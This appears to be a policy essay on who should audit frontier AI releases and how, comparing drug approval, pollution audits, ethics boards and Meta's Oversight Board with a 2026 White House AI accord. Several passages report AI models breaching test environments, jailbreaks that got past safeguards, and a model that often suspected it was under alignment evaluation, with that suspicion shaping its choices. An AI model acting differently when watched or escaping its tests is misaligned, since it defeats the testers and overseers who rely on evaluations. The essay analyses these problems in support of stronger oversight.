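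Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed letting the government block risky training as well. Medicine has had a similar process for decades.

### What drug approval suggests about deadlines

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it has to give the FDA evidence that the drug is safe and effective. The FDA can refuse approval if the evidence falls short. An AI developer in the United States needs no such approval, so it can release a model even if testing leaves doubt about whether the model is safe.

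Slow FDA reviews can harm patients by delaying drugs that would have helped them. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA accepted target times for its decisions, initially 12 months for most drugs and six months for urgent ones. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008) that the faster reviews gave patients the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 extra years of life. They put the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons at no more than 56,000 years of life.

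Faster review looks better overall on those figures, but the deadlines may have done harm. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that the FDA's approvals bunched up just before its deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, for example, the rate for the deadline group would be about 10%.

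Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate of 5.5 is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8. FDA officials also challenged the data in a letter to the journal. Difficult drugs may also explain the result, because they take longer to review and are therefore more likely to reach the deadline, but the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which were presumably difficult too. A later study by Carpenter and other colleagues, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. The evidence is good enough to concern anyone designing a deadline for AI reviews.

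The 30-day window could cause rushed tests, though not rushed approvals, since officials don't have to approve anything. A tester who notices something strange on day 28 has to either report a concern with little evidence or let the launch go ahead. Customers may assume a model is safe because the government has tested it, even if the testers ran out of time.

Thirty days is also short for the work involved. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a standard AI chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. To match that in 30 days, an outside tester would need almost 1,000 such chips running day and night. Testers don't have to repeat everything the developer has done, but they need enough time and computing power to find what it missed.

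A longer testing window would help, but the FDA's experience suggests that more reviewers would also help, with less delay for users. The clock could start only when testers have a working model and all the documents they need, and it could pause while they wait for answers. Testers could be required to list the tests they did not finish. The developer could then begin with a limited release while they completed the rest, instead of having to choose between a full release and none.

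### What tests before release can miss

An AI model can change within days, unlike a drug, which remains the same substance after approval. Anthropic replaced an important part of Fable's safeguards within three weeks of launch, so the tests done before 9 June did not fully describe the product that returned on 1 July. Developers may also connect a model to new tools or train it further. A watchdog could require new tests after any major change, but someone would have to define "major", and a small team of testers would struggle to keep up with a developer that updates its models every few weeks.

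People also keep finding new ways to misuse a model that hasn't changed. Fable went through thousands of hours of testing before its launch, but the dispute over the Amazon technique still came three days later. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It therefore relies partly on monitoring how customers use the model, so that it can block new attacks as they appear.

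With an open-weight model, the developer can't do this, and anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards. Outsiders should therefore test such a model without safeguards and judge it by the worst it can do. Open-weight releases are the hardest to reverse, yet Nolan's sources say that the White House framework appears to leave them out.

Even a strict American rule would not cover models from other countries. UK AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had hacking abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Defenders can use that gap to find and repair flaws before attackers get a comparable tool that nobody controls. If developers of open-weight models kept their current pace, delaying a closed model by 30 days would use up between a seventh and a quarter of the gap. This is a strong reason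 to give trusted defenders access while testing continues, as the US government did with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6.

Another problem is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of cases in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. A model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking could pass every test and still be dangerous.

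The suspicion doesn't prove that the model behaves differently, but the results of Anthropic's own checks are more worrying. Investigators looked inside the model for signs of what it was treating as true, and found that suspicion of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts they examined for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses these figures and criticizes Anthropic for giving little idea of how the choices changed. The model might have become more careful, or it might have solved a harmless puzzle in the way it thought the examiner wanted.

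To check whether a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, testers could suppress the internal signals linked to that detection, repeat the test and see whether its behaviour gets worse. This requires access to the model's inner workings, which testers who can only send it questions do not have. They could also compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. If the model showed signs of treating ordinary use as a test just as often as it did in real tests, it could not reliably limit its good behaviour to tests. But the records needed for this comparison exist only after release, and the developer holds them.

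## Who appoints and pays the reviewers

Outside testers usually examine an AI model because its developer invited them, and the developer can invite someone else next time. That gives testers a reason to go easy on the model even if nobody asks them to. To judge how independent a reviewer is, outsiders can check five facts: who selects the reviewer, who pays, who can dismiss the reviewer, what other business the reviewer has with the company, and who checks the reviewer's work.

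A reviewer can pass some of these checks and fail others. A government laboratory may take no money from a developer and still need its permission to test. A firm chosen by lot may hope to sell advice afterwards to the developer it reviews. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that evaluates safety controls it helped to design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits.

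### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on these arrangements comes from factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed how the factories' auditors were appointed and paid, then measured the effects on audit reports and pollution.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. The plant hired the auditor, whose team visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Among other safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke a dishonest auditor's certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while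 a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years and differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
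- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
- Engineers from technical colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

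The researchers also sent the engineers to some plants that were still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for dust and soot, but the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

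The new system cut that rate by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where they had the new incentives, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms joining the scheme. Some cheating probably continued, since auditors still reported 39% of dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% for the engineers.

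About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower at the plants under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre at plants where the average was 191 and the limit was 30, which helps explain why the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The estimate is sensitive to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

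Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Better audits changed what plants did mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect. But Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another.

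Suppose an audit firm earns $5 million a year, including $1 million from one client, and an honest but unfavorable report would have a 50% chance of losing it that client. The expected cost of honesty is then $500,000. If a false report has a 5% chance of exposure, and exposure would cost the firm a year's income, the expected cost of lying is only $250,000. Raising the chance of exposure to 20% increases that to $1 million, which makes honesty the cheaper choice. Random assignment instead removes the cost of honesty, because an honest report no longer loses the firm any business. But without repeat checks, an assigned auditor could still save money by skipping the tests, or take a bribe.

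### Which parts would work for AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. A fund can pay people to test AI models, as one paid people to test chimneys in Gujarat, as long as the fee covers the real cost of the work. The usual price in Gujarat was about half of what the researchers paid.

Random assignment is harder here because few organisations can test a frontier model, and they specialise. A simple lottery might send experts in biological weapons to test a model's hacking abilities. New testers also need time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when reviewers need this kind of time, as when a financial auditor has to learn a client's books. An oversight body could keep a list of qualified teams for each kind of risk, draw one at random and leave it in place for three years. The developer could object to a team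 that also worked for a competitor, but could not pick the replacement.

The repeat checks would be the hardest to copy. The limit for dust in Gujarat was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two engineers who measured the same chimney a few days apart should have got similar results. There is no such limit on how deceptive a model may be, and two good teams could attack the same safeguards for a month and find different weaknesses. Amazon's researchers found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards after other testers had spent thousands of hours attacking them. That doesn't mean the earlier testers were careless or dishonest.

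It would be hard to pay AI testers for accuracy when nobody knows the right answer, and a bonus for each weakness they found would encourage them to report trivial ones. But some of an external auditor's work resembles a pollution reading, because a second auditor can check it. The second auditor can check whether a company keeps the logs it says it does, whether its monitoring software was running on a given day, and whether its staff carried out the tests listed in a safety report.

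AI would also have far fewer audits to check than Gujarat did. If an auditor in Gujarat falsified ten readings, and the engineers selected each reading to repeat independently, they had an 89% chance of repeating at least one of the false ones. If six AI companies each had one audit a year, checking 20% of them would mean repeating about one a year. An oversight body would do better to recheck part of every audit.

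When a test is hard to repeat, the body could plant a fault and see whether the reviewer reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal like this by the economist David Rahman. For example, the body might secretly train a copy of a model to misbehave in certain situations, or arrange for a company to switch off one of its controls, before the reviewers arrive. Missing one planted fault would prove little, but a reviewing firm that kept missing them would have trouble defending its other reports.

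### GAO's undercover test of ethics boards

Investigators from GAO, the congressional auditor, submitted a deliberately flawed proposal to test commercial institutional review boards, which are private boards outside the organisation doing the research. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to Congress, describes how the investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the government's examples of products that pose a significant risk. The investigators asked three boards to approve a trial of it on people.

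One board unanimously approved the plan after asking for small changes, such as a consent form in simpler language. Its minutes described the plan as "probably very safe". The investigators had told the board that the FDA had already cleared the device, but nobody checked the FDA's public database, which had no record of it. The board also never asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the application.

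The other two boards asked for so much information that the investigators gave up. An employee of one later called the plan "junk", and a member of the other said it was the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". But none of the three boards questioned the forged licence.

Coast IRB, a Colorado company that advertised the speed of its reviews, approved the study. *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (Koustas, 2009) reports that the FDA found several violations and that Coast agreed to stop reviewing new studies regulated by the FDA. It then closed. A witness for Coast, quoted by Medical Device Daily (2009), called the test an "elaborate scheme" that had harmed the business unnecessarily. Boards have to trust applicants to some extent, but Coast could have asked for the animal results, as one of its competitors did.

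GAO also set up a fake review board with invented officials, a website and a mailbox. The board advertised "Fast Approval!", and GAO registered it with HHS, the federal health department, which did not check whether the information was true. HHS had three employees to handle about 600 registrations and related applications a month. A real company sent the fake board its plans for a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others made enquiries. A register of approved AI auditors could similarly make unqualified firms look official if nobody verified the entries.

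The investigation is weak evidence against commercial boards in general. Two of the three refused to approve the study as submitted, so payment by clients doesn't make every board careless. GAO chose boards with relatively light paperwork, and these may not have been typical. Even if GAO had picked the three at random, one approval would be consistent with a true approval rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

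GAO tested no university boards, so its results don't show that they would have done better. Kutz mentions a 1996 GAO report that found some boards spending only one or two minutes on a review, and a 1998 government report that boards were reviewing too many studies too quickly. Most boards had historically been at academic institutions, so much of this criticism probably applied to university boards. A university also has its own conflict of interest, because studies bring it grants and prestige. A fair comparison would send the same flawed studies to random samples of both kinds of board, along with some sound studies, since a board that rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

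### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised to hire outside auditors when their executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments.

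The accord describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological or chemical weapons. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work. Finally, a committee of independent board members should receive reports from all these people and make sure the company acts on them.

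The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, adds that the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same January date. The statement names SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, whereas the September reports named xAI.

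Under this timetable, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply. The company might be tempted to ask the auditor to help write them. The auditor would then be judging its own work, which is the conflict Desai warns about.

Each company can choose its own auditor. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, clear methods and outside checks on the auditors' work. Her company would probably benefit from such rules, but the fake review board shows why they are needed. Even with these rules, companies would still choose and pay their auditors.

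Financial auditing already has some of these protections. Under a 2002 law, a non-profit body decides who may audit public companies in the United States, investigates auditors and can fine them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Duflo and colleagues report that the government did not adopt the idea. The AI companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so the companies under audit will help write the rules.

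The public may learn little from the audits. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and neither the accord as reported nor the December statement contains a promise to publish the findings. Stan notes that the audits also have no completion date. A company could still meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the auditor hadn't tested anything.

The accord has no stated penalties either. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls it "nonbinding", and Duball describes the approach as self-regulation. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that ignored it would risk bad publicity and angering the White House. Those risks could matter, since the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, but they are much less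 predictable than the penalties in Gujarat.

The table compares the accord with the earlier cases.

| Question | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Commercial ethics board, 2009 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer? | The plant | A random draw | The client | The AI company |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | The client | The AI company |
| Who can dismiss the reviewer? | The plant, or the regulator for cheating | Only the regulator | The client, by going elsewhere | Not specified |
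| What other business is allowed? | Repeat audits for up to three years | Audits of plants under the old system | Repeat reviews | Not specified |
| Who checks the work? | The regulator, mostly as a formality | Engineers, for 20% of readings | Federal agencies, though HHS did not verify registrations | Not specified |

On these questions the accord is closer to the old system in Gujarat than to the new one. The companies could improve it on their own by naming their auditors, publishing the contract terms, and giving the auditors fixed-length appointments that only the independent directors could end early. They could also let auditors publish a summary that the company may check for trade secrets but not rewrite.

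### Four ways to pay for review

The simplest arrangement is for the company under review to pay the reviewer. This needs no new law, and the company that creates the risk bears the cost. The weakness is that a reviewer who hopes to be hired again may be lenient. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. In 2008 New York's attorney general got rating agencies to agree to payment in advance. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from withholding the fee after a bad report, but the developer could still hire a friendlier auditor next time.

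A pooled levy would collect money from all large developers, perhaps in proportion to their revenue or computing power, and a separate body would use it to choose and pay the reviewers. A reviewer's income would then not depend on any single report. But developers could still act together to pressure the body, especially if a few of them supplied most of the money. If the levy were voluntary, a company that paid 40% of it could threaten to leave. Even a compulsory levy can give those who pay it some influence. The FDA, for example, accepted deadlines for its reviews in return for fees from drug companies.

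The Gujarat experiment is stronger evidence for central payment than for a levy. The researchers raised the money themselves, so the plants had no chance to dispute the size of the fee or who should run the fund. The scheme also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that its effects might weaken over time, for example if the engineers who repeated the readings began to collude with the auditors.

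Reviewers paid by a government don't need to please developers, and the government can give them legal powers and classified information. But they are exposed to political pressure. A minister who wants a national company to beat its competitors might cut the budget of a reviewer who delays its model, or a government might push for a harsh finding against a company it dislikes. The US testing body, CAISI, answers to a president who wants companies to police themselves, and to the Commerce Department, which forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. This doesn't show that anyone has interfered with CAISI's findings, but a director with a fixed term and a budget set several years ahead would make interference harder.

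Government funding does not guarantee that reviews will be published either, as the unpublished White House framework shows. If the reviewers' findings stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether political pressure has changed them.

Philanthropy could pay for reviewers who want to avoid money from both companies and governments, and fund work that neither wants to see. But a small group might depend on one or two donors who have strong opinions about AI or investments in it. Grants also end, sometimes just as a team has learned to do the work well. And a charity cannot make a developer hand over a model, so a reviewer with no financial ties to a company may still hesitate to offend it.

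A compulsory levy seems the best way to fund regular audits, provided the companies don't control the body that spends it. Governments could pay for tests that involve military secrets. Philanthropic money would be most useful for rechecking a sample of the audits, because people who don't depend on the levy would have less reason to protect the auditors who do.

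## What reviewers can see and what they can stop

An honest reviewer with secure funding can still fail if the company withholds the evidence or ignores the verdict. Anyone setting up an oversight body therefore has to decide how much it may see and how it may act on its findings.

A review body has the least power when it can only advise the company in private. It has more influence if it can publish its advice, because outsiders then know when the company ignores it. Some bodies can also require the company to respond with reasons. Stronger ones can delay a release until the company fixes a problem, and the strongest can veto the release.

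Reviewers' access also varies. Anyone can read a company's public documents and test a model it has released. Fewer people can test internal versions, such as a model without its safeguards. The deepest access is to staff and records, including test results and incident logs. A tester with the released model can find out whether a jailbreak works, but needs the records to find out whether the company knew about it before launch.

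In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier list five choices for a company setting up a board: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. One possible responsibility is overseeing model releases and publications, much as an institutional review board oversees research on human subjects, but with a wider concern for safety and ethics. They warn that an ethics board can also do harm if other teams rely on it and check risks less carefully themselves. If that happened, a part-time board with time for only brief reviews would leave the company less safe than before.

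The table places seven bodies on the two scales.

| Body | What it reviews | Strongest power | Deepest access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's advisory council, 2019 | Google's use of AI | Advice | None, as it never met |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers, 2016–2018 | Health software for hospitals | Published advice | Staff and records |
| Axon's ethics board, 2018–2022 | Police technology | Published advice | Plans for some products |
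| Meta's Oversight Board, since 2020 | Posts on Meta's platforms | Veto over single posts, reasoned answers on policy | Meta's answers to its questions |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, since 2024 | Safety of new models | Delay | Briefings by senior managers |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, since 2023 | Who sits on the company's board | Choice of most directors | Unclear, as its agreement is unpublished |
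| A data monitoring committee | A clinical trial | Advice to stop | Results hidden from the investigators |

### Boards that could only advise

In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on difficult questions such as face recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it. Google had chosen the members itself and never explained what they could see or whether it would respond to them, so people had little reason to defend the council once its membership became controversial.

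DeepMind, an AI company that Google owns, gave outsiders much more access. In 2016 its health division appointed a panel of unpaid reviewers to examine its work with British hospitals. They could question staff, read agreements and commission outside audits, and they published a report each year. In their 2018 report, they warned that the division might gain too much power over the hospitals that used its software, and asked for more clarity about its relationship with Google. That November DeepMind announced that the team behind its main hospital app would move to Google. The panel ended, and the reviewers had no say in that decision.

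They also had no power to enforce the law. Britain's data protection regulator ruled in 2017 that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an ethics board in 2018. The board advised against putting face recognition in body cameras, and in 2019 Axon agreed not to do so for the time being. In 2022 a majority of the board advised against even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Schuett and colleagues note that Axon had not consulted the board about this plan and that nine of the 11 members resigned.

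Axon paused the project within days. The members' public protest probably helped, though many other people also objected. But the members could use resignation as pressure only once, and Axon's next ethics body had a narrower job, giving feedback on a limited number of products with a focus on racial equity. Axon had followed the original board's advice on face recognition, but the board could not make it do the same with the drones.

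### Who can stop a release at OpenAI and Anthropic?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began in May 2024 with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. That September, after the committee reviewed OpenAI's safeguards for 90 days, the company made it an independent committee of the board. The Decoder listed its members: Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who chairs it; the technology executive Adam D'Angelo; the retired general Paul Nakasone; and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. Senior managers brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee, along with the full board, can delay a release until OpenAI has dealt with any safety concerns.

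The committee's power became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business. Under terms agreed with the attorney general of Delaware, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release. Soon afterwards, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee has delayed several models or approved everything. OpenAI could publish how many releases the committee delays or changes each year without revealing technical secrets.

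The committee also depends for much of its information on managers, who may want to launch on time. A director who hears only a summary of the tests may never learn of a result that it left out. The committee would be harder to mislead if it could commission its own tests and hear from safety staff without their managers present.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works less directly. Its trustees hold no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, report that directors appointed by the trust now hold a majority of seats. The trust's documented use of its power has been to appoint directors, including the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. The directors can replace the chief executive or refuse to release a model. The trustees can't stop a release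 themselves. If they disagreed with the directors about one, they would have to change the board first, which would probably happen too late to stop it.

Yoshino and Lemos say Anthropic does more than many of its peers, but they object that the trust's governing agreement is not public, that trustees serve only one-year terms, and that shareholders can override the trust's decisions. The short terms worry me less than the override because the trustees elect their own successors.

 

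A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. The agreement is unpublished, so outsiders can't judge how easily shareholders could do this.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has the longest record with a body of this kind. It announced the Oversight Board in 2018, after scandals over privacy and hate speech, and the Board chose its first cases in October 2020. The Board's 21 members, from around the world, decide whether Meta was right to remove a post or leave it up. Their rulings on single posts bind Meta. The members also recommend policy changes, which Meta may reject but must answer publicly within 60 days.

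Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust and can't take back money it has already put in. It gave $130 million in 2019 and later another $150 million. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) mentions a further $30 million, while Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, cites a Reuters report that Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years. In May 2026 Meta extended the funding through 2028 but did not disclose the amount.

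The trust protects the members from punishment for a particular ruling, but Meta still decides whether to refill it. According to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, Meta cut the funding significantly this year, signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and told members it might then stop paying altogether. Meta has also been referring fewer cases to the Board. Just Security found that relying on a single company had not compromised the Board's independence, but suggested an industry-wide fund. Kate Klonick, a law professor who has studied the Board since its creation, thinks the money does make members less willing to push back.

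The Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. It picks cases that raise wider problems rather than trying to settle every complaint. By contrast, Appeals Centre Europe handles individual disputes from social media users under a European Union law, and received more than 24,000 in a year, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Platforms have to engage with the centre in good faith but don't have to follow its decisions, and it is still pressing them to say consistently whether they have followed them.

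The Board says Meta has honoured its binding rulings. Meta's record on the Board's recommendations is harder to judge. The Board's data team asks Meta for proof instead of accepting its word. In August 2025, the team classified 315 recommendations as follows.

| Status | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows that Meta carried out part of it | 47 | 15% |
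| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done it or already did it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined, in some cases after studying whether it was feasible | 46 | 15% |
| Meta omitted or reframed it | 26 | 8% |

The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, puts the share of recommendations Meta has implemented at 75%. The table supports a figure that high only if it includes unfinished work and claims without published proof. Meta had demonstrably carried out 34% at least in part. That share may rise as Meta completes more of the work, but no percentage shows whether Meta accepted the most important recommendations or the least burdensome ones.

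Some of the changes were substantial. Meta used to remove many posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", near the name of someone it considered dangerous. After it relaxed the rule on the Board's advice, the number of widely viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5%. The comparison covers different months, so news events may explain part of the rise. Meta also began labelling AI-generated content and now lets many first-time offenders avoid a penalty by completing a short lesson.

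The Board's access to information has been weaker than its power over posts. It relies on Meta to answer its questions, and Meta has not published the data the Board requested on the accuracy of its enforcement against violent speech. A whistleblower revealed "cross-check", a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before removal. The Board then obtained details that nobody outside Meta had seen and made 32 recommendations. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an AI ethics board could be a trusted contact for whistleblowers, which might expose such a programme sooner.

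Much of what Meta does lies outside the Board's remit. The Board began by reviewing decisions to remove posts, and it didn't start a trial of reviewing decisions to disable accounts until 2026. It can overrule Meta on a single post, but its influence is limited because it can't veto a new product or stop Meta from rewriting the rule behind a decision. In January 2025 Meta cut back fact-checking and loosened its rules on hate speech without warning the Board. The Board at first welcomed part of the change, then complained in April that Meta had acted "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", according to Reuters' *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

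### The Board's proposals for AI companies

Board members Yoshino and Lemos now recommend a similar arrangement for AI. Each frontier company would create an independent body that makes specific decisions and publishes its reasons. Its members would come from around the world, serve fixed terms and lose their seats only for misconduct or a similar cause. The company would fund the body irrevocably and respond publicly to its decisions, whether binding or advisory.

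The body would also need standards that the company could not change for its own convenience. Meta's board uses international human rights law. Anthropic has published a "constitution" of principles for its model Claude, but Yoshino and Lemos cite Suzanne Nossel, another member of Meta's board, who objects that nothing enforces it.

They write from experience, but the Board also has a stake in the idea. Its income from Meta is shrinking, and Platformer reports that one option is a new organisation to do similar work for other technology companies. In July 2026 the Board published a study of AI models and political speech. Constantin's *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns* (2026) reports the study's finding that leading models were twice as likely to refuse to criticise repressive governments. Bell's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free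 expression* (2026) describes the Board as trying to extend its influence beyond Meta. In October the Board followed the study with an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026). Tolomia reports that Meta had not moved forward on letting the Board work with AI companies, which would require changes to its legal documents.

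Critics doubt that the model works well enough to copy. Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* criticizes the Board for taking few cases, sometimes taking most of a year to decide one, and staying silent when reporters revealed that Meta's rules had let its chatbots engage in "sensual" roleplay with children. Paolo Carozza, one of the Board's leaders, told Platformer that acting like a court had held it back, because courts don't comment on matters nobody has brought before them. Klonick gave the Board a C but thought it had been worth creating, partly because it gives civil society groups an open way to reach the company.

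In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, legal scholar Douek (2024) also credits the Board with meaningful independence from Meta and with exposing processes that were otherwise completely opaque.

Speed is the biggest obstacle to using the Board's approach for AI releases. Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, though the delay may do harm, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. A review body for releases would have to decide in weeks, before the harm occurred, and on technical evidence that a panel of lawyers and human rights experts could not assess alone. The Board's methods are better suited to less urgent questions, such as which political requests a chatbot should refuse or whether a company broke its own published rules.

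### Why drug companies obey committees that only advise

In medicine, reviewers can have great influence even when they can only give advice. In many large drug trials, the patients, their doctors and the company paying for the trial do not know who is getting the new drug. A data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians sees the results for each group while the trial is under way. If the drug appears to be killing people, or works so well that withholding it would be wrong, the committee can recommend stopping the trial, but the company makes the final decision.

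Pfizer received such a recommendation in 2006. Its trial of torcetrapib, a drug that raises "good" cholesterol, had about 15,000 patients. All took a standard cholesterol drug, and half also took torcetrapib. By the end of November, 82 patients in the torcetrapib group had died, compared with 51 in the other group.

The two groups were almost the same size, so if torcetrapib made no difference, each of the 133 deaths was equally likely to occur in either group. The expected number in each was 66.5, with a standard deviation of √133 ÷ 2, or about 5.8. The number of deaths in the torcetrapib group was 2.7 standard deviations above the expected number, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, less than 1% of the time.

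Committees need strong evidence like this because they look at the data repeatedly. If a committee checked a harmless drug five times and raised the alarm whenever the result had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, it would raise a false alarm in about 14% of trials. The organisers therefore agree on stricter limits before the trial starts, which also makes it harder for anyone to argue that the committee changed its limits after seeing the data.

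Pfizer had spent about $800 million on torcetrapib, and its executives had been promoting the drug to investors two days before the committee recommended stopping the trial. Pfizer announced the committee's advice on 2 December, stopped the trial the same day, and abandoned the drug.

A company in this position has little choice but to follow the committee's advice, because so many other people can act on it. The committee has seen results that the company has not, so the company can't easily dispute its judgement. If the company continued the trial, it would have to explain the extra deaths to doctors, ethics boards and regulators, and patients would need to know about them before agreeing to stay in. If more people died, the letter recommending a stop would be powerful evidence in court.

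Before testing began, an AI company could agree with outside reviewers on which results should stop a release. The reviewers would receive the test results directly, at the same time as the company, and would send any recommendation to stop in writing to the company's directors and a regulator. The company could still go ahead with the release, but there would be a record that it had been warned.

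The comparison has limits. Deaths are much easier to count than deceptive behaviour by a model. An AI company also usually sees its own test results first, and can change the model or the test before an outsider looks. And if no regulator can refuse approval, the company loses one of the main reasons to obey the committee.

### AEF-1 and evaluators inside the companies

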